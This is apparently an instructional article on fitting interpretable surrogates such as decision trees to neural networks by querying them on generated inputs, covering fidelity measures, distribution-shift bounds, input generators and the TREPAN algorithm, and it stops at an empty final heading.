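# Querying a neural network on generated inputs to make an interpretable surrogate agree with it beyond the training data

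## Surrogates, queries and fidelity

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model fitted to reproduce the outputs of a complicated one. Here the complicated model is a trained neural network, called the original network, and the surrogate may be a decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a short program. People read the surrogate because the network is too hard to understand directly. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives three reasons: even the networks of that time had hundreds or thousands of parameters, the parameters interact, and the units inside a network often don't match any concept a specialist would recognise.

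A readable version of a network lets someone who relies on a medical diagnostic network check the grounds for its decisions, a scientist find out which regularity the network learned, and a developer design better input features. On some problems networks predict better than trees, so people want to understand the network even though a small tree trained directly on the data would also be readable.

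The usual method is to train a network on a table of inputs and labels, run it on the same inputs, and fit a decision tree to its outputs instead of the labels. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for reasoning over explanations, does this in five lines of code with a tree of depth three. The method never uses an input outside the table. The tree still assigns a class to every point of the input space, but away from the table that class is a by-product of where the cuts happened to fall. More generally, Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes how two models of the same kind can agree on every labelled input and disagree on an unlabelled one.

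*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports that this also happens in practice with Transformers, the architecture behind language models. Its simplified models were made by dimensionality reduction and clustering, and were not trees. They matched the originals well on familiar kinds of input but less well on tests of systematic generalisation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) applies this to safety work, where finding no mechanism for deception in a surrogate is far from a guarantee that the original model has none.

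Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, distinguish "empirical" surrogates, which must match the original model on a finite set of inputs, from "faithful" ones, which match it throughout a stated domain. Faithful surrogates exist for tree ensembles (collections of trees that vote), but even deciding whether a given tree is equivalent to a given ensemble is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Most surrogates in use are empirical. Someone fitting an empirical surrogate to a network can extend the finite set, because the network returns an output for any input, including inputs nobody has collected.

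### Networks and trees

A feed-forward network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum $z$ through a transfer function. Craven's networks used S-shaped functions. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is simpler: it returns $\max(0, z)$. As long as the same units stay at zero, the whole network reduces to one linear function, so a ReLU network divides the input space into linear regions with one such function on each (their number matters later, for the query budget). A very small ReLU network will do as an example. It takes an applicant's income $x_1$ and savings $x_2$, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and computes

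$$s = \max(0, x_1) - \max(0, x_1 - x_2) - 0.5,$$

and it approves a loan when $s$ is positive. Where $x_2$ is at least $x_1$, the middle term is zero and the score is $x_1 - 0.5$. Elsewhere the score is $x_2 - 0.5$. There are two linear regions, which meet along the diagonal of the square, and the network approves exactly when both features exceed 0.5.

A decision tree is a flowchart in which each internal node usually compares one feature with a threshold and sends the input down a branch. The leaf at the end of the path gives the class. Standard algorithms grow the tree greedily, choosing the cut that leaves the two resulting groups purest in class and repeating within each group until the groups are pure or too small to divide. These cuts run parallel to the axes, so a tree needs a staircase of them to approximate a slanted or curved boundary. The loan network doesn't pose this problem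 because two cuts reproduce it exactly.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is the probability that surrogate and original network agree on an input drawn from a stated distribution. Write $f$ for the network, $g$ for the surrogate and $D$ for the distribution:

$$\mathrm{fid}_D(g, f) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\,g(x) = f(x)\,\right].$$

Disagreement is one minus this number. In practice, the fitter estimates agreement by drawing inputs and counting the matches, which is how *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) scores a three-level tree. The input distribution is part of the definition, so a percentage reported without it means little. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) specifies the inputs by scoring a surrogate on a named "use set", and warns that a single surrogate for a whole domain may smooth over regimes where the original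 behaves differently.

Accuracy compares a model's outputs with the true labels, whereas fidelity compares the surrogate's outputs with the network's, including the network's mistakes. Each measure only loosely constrains the other. For example, if the surrogate and network agree on 95% of inputs and the network is right on 90%, the surrogate is right on between 85% and 95%.

Because of that slack, a surrogate that closely matches an accurate network can still predict worse than a simple baseline. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts medical insurance costs. Agreement and accuracy were both measured by R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. The surrogate matched the network at 0.92. Against the actual costs, the network scored 0.87, a linear model trained directly on the data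 scored 0.78, and the surrogate scored only 0.67. It is a bit odd that the surrogate fell so far below the other linear model. If both were exact least-squares fits, scored on the data they were fitted to, about 85% of the network's squared error would have to be a linear function of the inputs, and a well-trained network should have removed most of that. Training details or the choice of test data probably explain some of the gap, but the basic point still holds.

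Another of Eshbaugh's experiments shows how much the distribution matters. On California house prices, with training restricted to the middle 80% of incomes, the linear surrogate matched the network with an R² of about 0.65 inside that range and about the same in the top tenth, but only 0.289 in the bottom tenth. R² divides the squared error by the variance of the network's outputs in the slice, so part of the drop may come from a narrower spread of outputs there. In the top tenth, the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did, although its fidelity to the network was about the same as in the training range.

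### Approximation error and sampling error

Suppose the surrogate has to stay small, say a tree of at most ten leaves. Some tree of that size, $g^*$, agrees with the network best under $D$. The tree $\hat g$ that the fitter actually obtains from a finite number of queries will usually do worse. Its disagreement splits in two:

$$1 - \mathrm{fid}_D(\hat g, f) = \underbrace{1 - \mathrm{fid}_D(g^*, f)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{fid}_D(g^*, f) - \mathrm{fid}_D(\hat g, f)}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

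Approximation error is the disagreement with the network that remains even in the best surrogate of the permitted size. Sampling error is the further disagreement that comes from fitting to finitely many queries. More queries reduce only the sampling error, and only if they fall where $D$ puts some weight. A greedy algorithm adds its own error, since it can miss $g^*$ even with unlimited data. Vidal and Ferry note that exact solvers for optimal trees can use the network's outputs in place of true labels, which would remove that error on problems small enough for the solver.

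Approximation error is easy to find in published work. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) fits a tree of fixed depth to the predictions of a graph classifier, and attributes the remaining disagreement to the limited set of tests available to the tree and the cap on its size. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) studies surrogates that only have to match a network near one input. Ordinary trees matched the networks less well as the networks grew more complex, which the paper attributes to axis-parallel cuts that cannot follow smooth boundaries. LIME generates its own inputs around the one being explained, so a shortage of queries is unlikely to be the main cause. Trees with gradual splits matched the networks better, though a gradual split is harder to read than a yes-or-no question.

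### Membership queries and where inputs come from

A query is one input given to the original network, together with the output it returns. Learning theory calls this a membership query. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defines it as asking whether an element belongs to an unknown set. For the loan network, the unknown set is the inputs it approves, and running the network answers the query.

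Settles distinguishes three ways of obtaining the inputs. With a pool, the fitter has a large collection of unlabelled inputs and picks the most useful ones. With a stream, inputs arrive one at a time from their natural source, and the fitter decides whether to query the network on each one or discard it. With synthesis, the fitter constructs the input. A pool or a stream contains only inputs that its source provides. If no past applicant had both a high income and low savings, for example, a pool of past applicants won't include that combination. Synthesis can produce such missing inputs, and TREPAN, the tree-extraction algorithm in Craven's thesis, relies on it.

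Synthesising queries had a mixed reputation when people supplied the labels. Settles recounts a 1992 experiment by Baum and Lang in which many of the handwritten characters that the learner constructed contained no symbol the human labellers could recognise. Angluin had raised a similar worry about simulated X-rays. A network avoids this labelling problem because it returns an output for any input of the right format, but its output on a meaningless image may not be worth imitating.

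Angluin also shows why the goal has to be agreement under a distribution. With $n$ yes-or-no features, a concept can be true of exactly one of the $2^n$ combinations. Each membership query answered "no" then rules out only one combination, so exact identification can take $2^n - 1$ queries, or 1,048,575 for 20 features. If a small error under a fixed distribution is acceptable, the number of random labelled examples needed grows only linearly with $n$. Any combination with appreciable probability will almost certainly have appeared among the examples, and a wrong guess about the rest adds very little error. This is a worst case, and real networks are surely more regular, but a network can always have an exception at an input nobody has queried.

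### A worked example with an empty corner

In the earlier loan network example, income and savings tend to go together among 60 past applicants: 27 are low on both, 27 are high on both, 6 have a low income and high savings, and none has a high income and low savings. The example assumes that the whole population has the same shares (45%, 45%, 10% and zero), with applicants spread evenly within each quarter of the square.

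A greedy tree fitted to the network's outputs on these 60 applicants makes only one cut, because income alone separates the 27 approvals from the 33 refusals. If the nearest incomes on either side are 0.49 and 0.53, the cut is halfway between them, at 0.51. On new applicants from the same population, the tree disagrees with the network only for those who are high on both features and have an income between 0.50 and 0.51. They make up 2% of the high-high quarter, or 0.9% of all applicants, so fidelity is 99.1%. In the empty corner, the tree approves nearly everyone, while the network refuses them all. Fidelity there is 2%, but no test set drawn from the population would reveal this, however large.

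A single query in the corner is very likely to expose the problem, and a few dozen are enough to fix it. If the fitter generates 30 random inputs there, the network outputs "refuse" for all 30. The fitter then adds a second cut, on savings, beneath the tree's "approve" leaf to separate these inputs from the 27 approvals. If the highest savings among the queries are 0.48 and the lowest among the approvals are 0.52, the cut is at 0.50.

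| Surrogate | Fidelity on the population | Fidelity in the empty corner | Fidelity over the whole square |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut, 60 applicants only | 99.1% | 2% | 75% |
| Two cuts, 30 queries added | 99.1% | 100% | 99.5% |
| One cut, 30 queries added | 90% | 100% | 75% |

The last column treats every point of the square as equally likely. The improvement in the second row does not reduce agreement on real applicants. All of the disagreement it removes was sampling error for a two-cut tree, but 60,000 more applicants from the same population would not have removed it, because none of them would have fallen in the empty corner. Filling that corner took few queries because it was the only empty one. Halving each of 20 features in the same way gives 1,048,576 blocks, and 30 queries in each would total about 31 million.

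The third row shows the result when the tree may have only one cut. On the 90 labelled inputs, a cut on income gets all 30 queries wrong, while a cut on savings gets only the 6 applicants with a low income and high savings wrong, so the algorithm switches to savings. The tree now agrees with the network in the queried corner, but it approves those low-income applicants, a tenth of the population, whom the network refuses. Fidelity over the whole square is still 75%, because the error has moved to the opposite corner. No one-cut tree does better over the square, so the remaining 25% is approximation error, which further queries cannot reduce.

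The number of queries in the corner acts as a weight. The one-cut tree cuts at income when there are fewer than six and at savings when there are more. Someone who picks 30 because it sounds reasonable therefore gives an empty corner more weight than one in ten real applicants, probably without meaning to.

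## Choosing where agreement is wanted and generating inputs there

In the loan example, 30 queries in an empty corner outweighed a tenth of the real applicants because nobody had decided how much the corner should count. That weight is set by choosing a target distribution, which is the distribution of inputs on which people will trust the surrogate. This choice should come before generating any inputs, since the same queries can improve agreement under one target and reduce it under another.

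### Which inputs should count

The usual choices for where the surrogate should agree with the network are the distribution the training data came from, a uniform distribution over the whole input space, and a specific population that differs from the training data, such as the patients of a second hospital.

Craven chose the data distribution for TREPAN. He argues that in many domains no concise tree describes the network faithfully everywhere, so the tree should be most faithful where examples are most likely to occur. A small tree's unavoidable errors do least harm where few inputs fall. The one-cut loan tree is an extreme case, since the choice of cut changes its fidelity on real applicants but not over the whole square.

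The argument for uniform coverage is that people may use the surrogate on inputs nobody foresaw. For example, an auditor might use the loan tree on an applicant unlike any past one. Craven grants that uniform sampling is reasonable if the goal is equally high fidelity everywhere.

Uniform sampling favors different regions of the input space depending on how the features are scaled. If incomes run from 1,000 to 1 million, sampling income uniformly puts about 90% of the queries above 100,000, while sampling its logarithm uniformly puts only a third of them there.

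A named population is the easiest target if someone can supply rows from it, even unlabelled ones. Craven mentions uncharacterised DNA sequences and a robot's saved sensor readings as ready-made queries. A second hospital could likewise supply patient records without diagnoses.

It is hard to do without real data entirely, because a query shows what the network does with an input but not how often that input occurs. In a related formal result cited by Freund, Seung and colleagues, Eisenberg and Rivest showed that constructed queries cannot reduce the number of examples needed for PAC learning, the standard guarantee that error is probably small under an unknown distribution.

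### How far agreement carries from one distribution to another

Often the fitter can sample from one distribution while users care about another. Let $q$ be the density of the query distribution, $p$ the density of the target distribution, and $A$ the set of inputs on which surrogate and network disagree. Then

$$\Pr_p[A] = \int_A p(x)\,dx = \int_A \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx \;\le\; C \int_A q(x)\,dx = C\,\Pr_q[A], \qquad C = \max_x \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

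So disagreement under the target is at most $C$ times disagreement under the query distribution. If the target includes a region where the fitter never queries, as with the empty corner, $C$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

With independent features, the density ratio is the product of one ratio per feature, so it can grow exponentially with the number of features. If the maximum ratio is 1.5 for each of 20 features, a fairly mild shift, then $C = 1.5^{20} \approx 3{,}300$. For a surrogate that disagrees with the network on 0.1% of the query distribution, the upper bound on disagreement on the target distribution is then about 330%, which is uninformative because disagreement can't exceed 100%. Guaranteeing at most 5% on the target would require disagreement of about 0.0015% on the query distribution. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 200,000 fresh queries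 without a single disagreement, which is feasible for most networks. Finding a small tree that agrees so closely is harder.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that all the disagreement sits where the ratio is highest. Take 20 independent yes-or-no features, each "yes" in half of the queries but in three quarters of the target population. Each "yes" multiplies the ratio by 1.5, and each "no" multiplies it by 0.5. If the 0.1% of disagreement falls on the queries with the highest ratios, it becomes about 19% under the target. That is well below the bound of 330% but still 190 times the measured figure. Disagreement can also rise sharply with an ordinary surrogate. A leaf that requires ten particular features to be "yes" receives about 0.1% of the queries and 5.6% of the target population, so one wrong leaf is enough to raise disagreement from 0.1% to 5.6%.

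Features whose distribution stays the same don't increase $C$. If only two of the 20 features shift and the rest behave as before given those two, $C$ is $1.5^2 = 2.25$, and 0.1% becomes at most 0.225%. It therefore helps to specify which features will shift instead of preparing for any shift (a later section covers fitting for the worst case over a set of shifts).

Someone unsure which of two targets to choose can also draw half the queries from each. The density of the mixture is at least half that of either target, so $C$ is at most 2 for both, however many features there are. Mixing real applicants with points from the uniform square therefore keeps $C$ small. But the surrogate must agree with the network on the mixture, and Craven's point about small trees applies again here.

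### Generating the inputs

When real rows are scarce, whoever fits the surrogate needs a way to generate more. The simplest is to draw each feature independently from its own distribution in the data, which Craven does by default. He uses training-set frequencies for categorical features and a kernel density estimate for numerical ones. Sampling from that estimate amounts to picking a training value at random and adding a little Gaussian noise.

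Drawing features independently breaks the links between them. In the loan population, 45% of applicants have a high income and 45% have low savings, but nobody has both. With independent draws, $0.45 \times 0.45$, or about 20%, of the queries have both. These unrealistic queries help here because they reveal the missing cut. The drawback for real applicants is also small. $C$ is about 1.8, since 45% of applicants but only about 25% of the queries are high on both features. But with ten unrelated pairs of features like this one, $C$ would be about 400.

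Common quality scores can hide this weakness. *Hierarchical Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2026) compares real and generated category frequencies one column at a time. On the Adult census data, the average distance (zero is perfect) was 0.007 for independent draws, 0.081 for CTGAN and 0.101 for TVAE, two neural generators for tables. Independent draws should do well on such a score because they copy each column's frequencies and the score doesn't measure relationships between columns.

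A mixture model keeps some of the links between features. It divides the rows into clusters, picks a cluster in proportion to its size and draws the features independently within it. With the three occupied quarters of the loan square as clusters, it would reproduce the population exactly and generate no inputs in the empty corner. TREPAN also keeps some of the links by re-estimating the feature distributions inside branches of the tree, as the next section explains.

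MUNGE, which Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil proposed in 2006, creates new rows by recombining neighbouring ones. It pairs each row with its nearest neighbour and, for each feature, swaps their values with a set probability. When it swaps a numerical feature, it draws each new value from a normal distribution centred on the other row's value, with a spread proportional to the gap between the two. According to the blog post *Model Compression and MUNGE*, the results are very sensitive to the swap probability and the spread. Because neighbours resemble each other, the new rows stay close to the old ones. In the loan example, MUNGE would generate rows in the empty corner only near the centre of the square, where an applicant low on both features can have a neighbour high on both.

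Generative models are trained to reproduce the whole joint distribution. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network is trained to turn random noise into rows that a second network, trained to detect generated rows, will classify as real. Liu, Fusi and Mackey (2018), in *Model Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks*, compared GAN rows with MUNGE rows for compressing a random forest of 500 trees into a single tree. They generated nine GAN rows for each real one, and the forest labelled all the rows. They measured performance on the Higgs particle data by accuracy and on the other two data sets by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

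| Data set and number of real rows | Forest | Tree from real rows | Tree from MUNGE rows | Tree from GAN rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs, 1,000 | 66.4% | 56.5% | 58.3% | 59.0% |
| Higgs, 100,000 | 72.6% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 69.6% |
| MAGIC telescope, 10,000 | 0.935 | 0.895 | 0.909 | 0.918 |
| Evergreen web pages, 5,000 | 0.889 | 0.856 | 0.878 | 0.882 |

Both generators beat the real rows alone every time, and the GAN beat MUNGE even though MUNGE's scores are the best over all its settings. (For the larger Higgs set, the paper's text gives the GAN result as 68.5%, not 69.6%.) These results probably overstate the benefit for readable surrogates. Liu and colleagues left the tree's size at the software's default, which is unlimited, and a tree grown on hundreds of thousands of rows can have far too many leaves to read. A ten-leaf tree has less sampling error, so extra rows can improve it less.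 The scores also measure how well the tree predicts the true labels, so they are only indirect evidence of its fidelity to the forest.

Recent work uses better generators but has much the same limitations. *GEAR* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compresses tabular foundation models, which are large networks that read a whole labelled table along with the row to classify. It discards the generator's own labels and uses the generated rows only to query the large network. It then refits the small model on real rows, using both the true labels and the large network's outputs.

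With the main generator, going from one generated row per real row to ten raised a small network's average AUC on two-class tasks by 0.0098, before any refitting on real rows. Going from ten to forty added only 0.0029. The gains levelled off at a different value for each generator. Even with many rows from a copula, a simple statistical model of dependence between variables, the small network often had a lower AUC than one fitted to real rows alone.

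Qin and colleagues explain the plateau with an error bound that has two terms. One shrinks with the square root of the number of queries. The other stays fixed and is proportional to the total variation distance between real and generated rows, the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. The same distance gives a bound on disagreement:

$$\Pr_p[A] \le \Pr_q[A] + \mathrm{TV}(p, q).$$

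This bound avoids the very large values of $C$, but it isn't necessarily more useful. For the 20 yes-or-no features above, the distance is about 0.77, so the guarantee is roughly 77%, while the true worst case is 19%. The fixed term is a plausible explanation for the plateau. The small model's limited capacity would also produce a plateau, but it is less obvious why the plateau's height would then depend so much on the generator.

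The results for tree-based models were less encouraging. On two-class tasks with the foundation model TabPFN as the original, boosted trees (ensembles that add up many small trees) fitted only to generated rows scored 2.6 to 2.7 AUC points below trees trained directly on the true labels. After the refit on real rows, they scored about 1.3 to 1.4 points above that baseline. With another foundation model, TabICL, generated rows alone gave a gain of 0.8 to 1.0 points. Someone fitting a single tree should probably include the real rows, and shouldn't assume that results for small networks apply to trees.

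Pereira, Khadka and Lei (2026), in *TabKD*, assume that the training data is unavailable, so they aim for coverage rather than realism. Their method divides each feature into eight bins, with boundaries where the original model's output tends to change. It then trains a generator to spread its rows evenly over the 64 bin combinations for each pair of features, and to find rows on which the original and the small model disagree. With 20 features there are 190 pairs and therefore 12,160 combinations, and each row covers 190 of them. Covering every combination of bins across all 20 features would require $8^{20}$ rows, about a billion billion.

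Inputs that cover all pairs of feature values equally can still miss combinations of three. With three yes-or-no features, the four combinations with an even number of "yes" values include every pair equally often. A generator that produced only these would score perfectly on pair coverage but never produce the other four combinations. Pereira and colleagues leave coverage of combinations of three or more as an open question.

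The small network agreed with the original model more often than five rival methods did in 14 of 16 settings. When the original was itself a network, agreement ranged from 91.0% to 97.0%. On the Adult data, replacing the learned feature bins with bins of equal width cut agreement from 92% to 87% for a network and from 84% to 59% for a random forest. The rivals had 9,600 queries each. TabKD trained for 630 steps on batches of 128, so it may have used several times as many, and part of its lead may come from the extra queries. Pereira and colleagues measured agreement on held-out rows of the original data sets, so the result is good evidence that broad coverage can work without training data, but weak evidence about agreement in regions covered only by generated inputs.

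A generator can also search for informative inputs instead of imitating a distribution. *Extracting decision trees from trained neural networks* (Krishnan, Sivakumar and Bhattacharya, 1999) uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the better candidates in a population. The algorithm queries the network to find prototypes, a selection step keeps a subset, and a standard tree learner (ID3 or C5.0) fits a tree to those. If the search favours inputs with extreme outputs, it needs no data to reach remote regions. The loan network's score is the smaller of the two features, minus 0.5, so such a search would find approvals near (1, 1) and refusals along both axes, including the empty corner. But prototypes far from the boundary give little information about where it is. In the loan example, cuts halfway between them would land near 0.5 only because the boundary happens to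 lie in the middle.

### Outputs on impossible inputs

Most of these generators produce some rows that could never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. Filtering by known rules removes the obvious ones, but *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) points out that rows can satisfy all the rules and still have the wrong statistics.

Before the handwriting experiment that Settles recounts, Baum and Lang had tested their query-learning method on artificial target networks. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that with human labellers, the typical query was something like a blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and people answered very inconsistently. These queries were meant to locate the boundary between the digits, which someone fitting a surrogate also wants to do.

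Angluin and colleagues responded by allowing the answer "I don't know". In one version of their model, the learner may classify inputs that receive this answer however it likes, on the grounds that its answer doesn't matter if a person can't tell what the blur is. An ordinary classifier can't answer "I don't know". It assigns the blur the same class every time, so there are no inconsistent answers to serve as a warning.

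The class a network assigns to a generated input far from the training data may reflect nothing it learned. Training constrains the network's outputs on and near the training data. Further away, they depend on the architecture, the random starting weights and how the fitted function extrapolates. One way to check is to train a second network on the same data from different starting weights. If the two disagree on a generated input, the training data did not determine the output. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data did determine it, because the shared architecture could also produce agreement.

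Imitating arbitrary outputs makes a small surrogate worse on other inputs. If a high income with low savings were impossible, querying the network there would have made the one-cut tree worse on real applicants for no benefit. The fitter should then leave the impossible inputs out of both the queries and the fidelity measurement, as Angluin and colleagues' rule suggests.

The behaviour still matters if the input can reach the network anyway. Faulty sensors, data-entry mistakes and attackers produce rows that no accurate record would contain, and a deployed network acts on them whether or not its output reflects anything it learned. The behaviour also matters when people ask the surrogate what-if questions. Raising an applicant's income while holding everything else fixed can easily create a combination that never occurs, and the person asking wants to know what the network would do with it.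 Often an "impossible" combination is just one that nobody has seen yet, as with the loan network's empty corner. Leaving an input out is safest when something outside the network blocks it, such as a form that accepts only one marital status per applicant.

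## Sampling at every node of a tree: TREPAN

Generating all the inputs before growing a tree leaves little data for choosing the lower cuts. If 1,000 inputs split evenly at each level, only about 31 reach a node five levels down. Because the network can label more inputs at any time, TREPAN generates new ones for each node as the tree grows.

TREPAN grew out of a rule-extraction method that Craven and Shavlik (1994) presented in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*. They treated the task as learning from examples that the network labels, whereas earlier methods had searched through possible rules. According to Craven, this precursor used subset queries, which check whether the network puts every input in some region into a given class. These queries are easy to answer for a network with a single layer but hard for one with hidden units. TREPAN therefore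 uses membership queries, which take little computation to answer for any model, although each answer covers only one input rather than a whole region.

Craven also switched from rules to trees. As a rule set grows, the parts of the input space that no rule covers become harder to find. In a tree, every input reaches some leaf, so the algorithm only has to find the leaves where agreement with the network is poor.

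### How the tree grows

Craven and Shavlik first described TREPAN in 1995 in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, and Craven's thesis refined the algorithm a year later. TREPAN first relabels the training data with the network's outputs and models each feature separately, using the frequencies and kernel density estimates described earlier. If fewer training examples than a set minimum reach a node, it generates enough inputs to make up the difference. For example, it generates 960 inputs if the minimum is 1,000 and 40 training examples reach the node. The generated inputs satisfy all the tests on the path from the root, and the network labels them.

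In the thesis version, only training examples pass down to the children, so each child gets a fresh sample of generated inputs. A tree with 31 internal nodes and 32 leaves needs at most 630,000 queries at 10,000 inputs per node.

TREPAN chooses the test at a node by information gain, which measures how much the test reduces uncertainty about the class the network assigns. It starts from the best single condition and tries to extend it into an m-of-n test, which is true when at least $m$ of $n$ listed conditions hold. For example, 2-of-{$x_1$, not $x_2$, $x_3$} is true when at least two of its three conditions hold. Each extension adds one condition and either keeps $m$ the same or raises it by one. The thesis version keeps the two best candidates at each step and accepts an extension only if it divides the sample significantly differently from the test it extends, as judged by a chi-squared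 test.

For the loan network, this search can find the exact answer in one test, 2-of-{income > 0.5, savings > 0.5}. Income perfectly separates approvals from refusals among the 60 real applicants, so adding savings doesn't improve the split. But about a fifth of the inputs generated at the root fall in the empty corner. Across all the generated inputs, the information gain is roughly 0.36 bits for income alone and 0.81 bits for both conditions together.

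Large m-of-n tests are compact but not very readable. Craven's sample tree for recognising protein-coding DNA has only two tests, an 11-of-13 and a 14-of-28. The second would list 40,116,600 combinations of 14 conditions if written out with "and" and "or". Anyone can apply it to a given sequence by counting the conditions it meets, but it is hard to picture the set of sequences that pass. Craven therefore reports the number of conditions in a tree as well as the number of nodes.

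Most tree learners finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN always expands the leaf with the highest value of

$$\text{reach}(N) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(N)),$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at node $N$, and fidelity is the agreement with the network among them. A leaf that receives 60% of inputs at 95% fidelity scores 0.03, while one that receives 5% at 60% fidelity scores 0.02, so the first is expanded sooner although its own agreement is much better. Rarely visited regions stay coarse until late, and under a tight size limit they may never be refined.

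TREPAN stops growing the tree when it reaches a limit on the number of internal nodes. The thesis version also sets aside a tenth of the training data and returns the tree from the growing sequence that agrees best with the network on those rows. This selection can lose some of the agreement gained beyond the training data. If TREPAN used only single conditions on the loan network, the trees with one and two cuts would both have 99.1% fidelity on real applicants. Real rows would not distinguish them, even though only the tree with two cuts is right in the empty corner.

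### Drawing an input that reaches a given node

When every test on the path is a single condition, the algorithm draws an input by restricting each feature's distribution to the allowed values and sampling from what is left. An m-of-n test makes this harder because an input can pass it in several ways.

Craven works through an example with a numerical feature $x_1$, uniform between 0 and 1, and a feature $x_2$ that is equally likely to be yes or no. To reach the node, an input must satisfy $x_1 > 0.4$ and then pass the test 1-of-{$x_1 < 0.6$, $x_2$ = yes}.

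1. The first test is a hard constraint, so $x_1$ is now uniform between 0.4 and 1.
2. Under that distribution, $x_1 < 0.6$ has probability 1/3, and $x_2$ = yes has probability 1/2.
3. The algorithm picks one of the two conditions to enforce, in proportion to these probabilities. It picks the condition on $x_1$ with probability 2/5 and the one on $x_2$ with probability 3/5.
4. Suppose it picks $x_2$ = yes. The m-of-n test is now satisfied, so it draws $x_1$ freely between 0.4 and 1 and might return $x_1 = 0.65$, $x_2$ = yes.

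The procedure generates too many inputs that meet both conditions of the m-of-n test. Such inputs would make up 25% of draws from the features' joint distribution given the constraints, but they make up 40% of the procedure's output, because it enforces one condition and then often meets the other by chance. Craven's description of the output as a draw from that distribution therefore isn't quite right.

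The distortion is harmless here but grows with $m$. Take a 5-of-10 test on independent yes-or-no features, with each condition true half the time. Of the inputs that pass, 39% meet exactly five conditions. TREPAN's procedure makes five conditions true and leaves the other five to chance, so only one in 32 of the inputs it generates, or about 3%, meets exactly five. Below a large $m$-of-$n$ test, TREPAN therefore rarely queries the network on inputs that barely pass it. Drawing inputs freely and discarding those that fail would fix this, but it wastes most of the draws once a path has many tests. Later samplers, such as the one in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), address that problem.

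TREPAN also never uses the same feature in two m-of-n tests on one path. Without this rule, finding an input that passes all the tests could become a satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard in general.

### Re-estimating the features inside a branch

Sampling each feature independently loses the correlations between features. TREPAN recovers some of them by re-estimating the feature distributions at a node from the training examples that reach it. For example, if patients over 60 tend to have high blood pressure, TREPAN samples blood pressure in the branch for patients over 60 from a distribution estimated from those patients.

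A local estimate rests on fewer examples, so TREPAN adopts it only when there is good evidence that the node's distribution differs from that of the nearest ancestor with its own estimate. It compares the two one feature at a time, leaving out features that the path already constrains. It uses a chi-squared test for categorical features and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, for numerical ones. A significant difference in one feature is enough for the node to get its own estimate. Testing many features would produce false alarms, so TREPAN divides the overall significance level, 10% in the thesis, by the number of tests. With 20 features, each test is at 0.5%. Nodes with few examples will rarely pass such a strict test, so they usually keep their ancestor's estimate.

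More realistic queries can cover less of the input space. Suppose again that the loan tree uses single conditions and has just split on income. All 27 applicants in the high-income branch have savings above 0.5, compared with 55% of all applicants. The gap of 0.45 is well above the threshold of about 0.28, so TREPAN switches to the local estimate. With the root's estimate, about 45% of the inputs generated in this branch would have had low savings, placing them in the empty corner.

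Under the local estimate, inputs land in the corner only because of the kernel's noise. The kernel's width is one over the square root of the number of examples. For 27 applicants the width is 0.19, which puts about 15% of the inputs in the corner. With 10,000 applicants in the same proportions, it falls to 0.015, and only about 1% land there, nearly all within a few hundredths of the boundary. The second cut would probably still appear, but if the network approved some applicants deeper in the corner, TREPAN would be unlikely to find them.

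### When a node becomes a leaf

TREPAN stops dividing a node when all the answers there agree and there are enough of them. Let $p$ be the probability that an input at the node belongs to the most common class. If all $n$ answers so far agree, the one-sided confidence bound that Craven uses reduces to

$$p \ge \frac{n}{n + z^2},$$

where $z$ is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability equal to the significance level. Setting the right-hand side to $1 - \varepsilon$ and solving for $n$ gives the number of unanimous answers required:

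$$m = \frac{z^2(1 - \varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Craven and Shavlik set both $\varepsilon$ and the significance level to 0.05 in 1995. This gives $z = 1.645$ and $m = 2.706 \times 0.95 / 0.05 = 51.4$, so a node becomes a leaf after 52 unanimous answers, and a single different answer keeps it open. The bound is approximate. If exactly 5% of inputs at the node belonged to another class, 52 answers would all agree about 6.9% of the time, and it would take 59 answers to bring that down to 5%. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 raises the number of answers the formula requires to 268.

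The formula hardly matters in the thesis, because the algorithm collects 10,000 inputs at a node before checking it. At the thesis's stricter 1% significance level, 10,000 unanimous answers satisfy the rule for any $\varepsilon$ of about 0.05% or more.

Even a long run of unanimous answers can miss a single exception like the one in Angluin's worst case. Suppose a leaf leaves ten yes-or-no features unconstrained, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and the network gives a different answer for just one of their 1,024 combinations. The 52 answers miss that combination 95% of the time, while 10,000 almost always include it. With 20 unconstrained features, even 10,000 answers miss it 99% of the time.

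The confidence level also applies only to inputs drawn the way TREPAN draws them. Craven similarly notes that PAC guarantees hold only for examples from the true distribution, not for samples from an estimate of it. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) describes a later algorithm, TREPAC, that uses PAC bounds to set both the number of inputs and the number of internal nodes. The bounds give a principled sample size, but the inputs must still come from the right distribution.

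### Fidelity on held-out data

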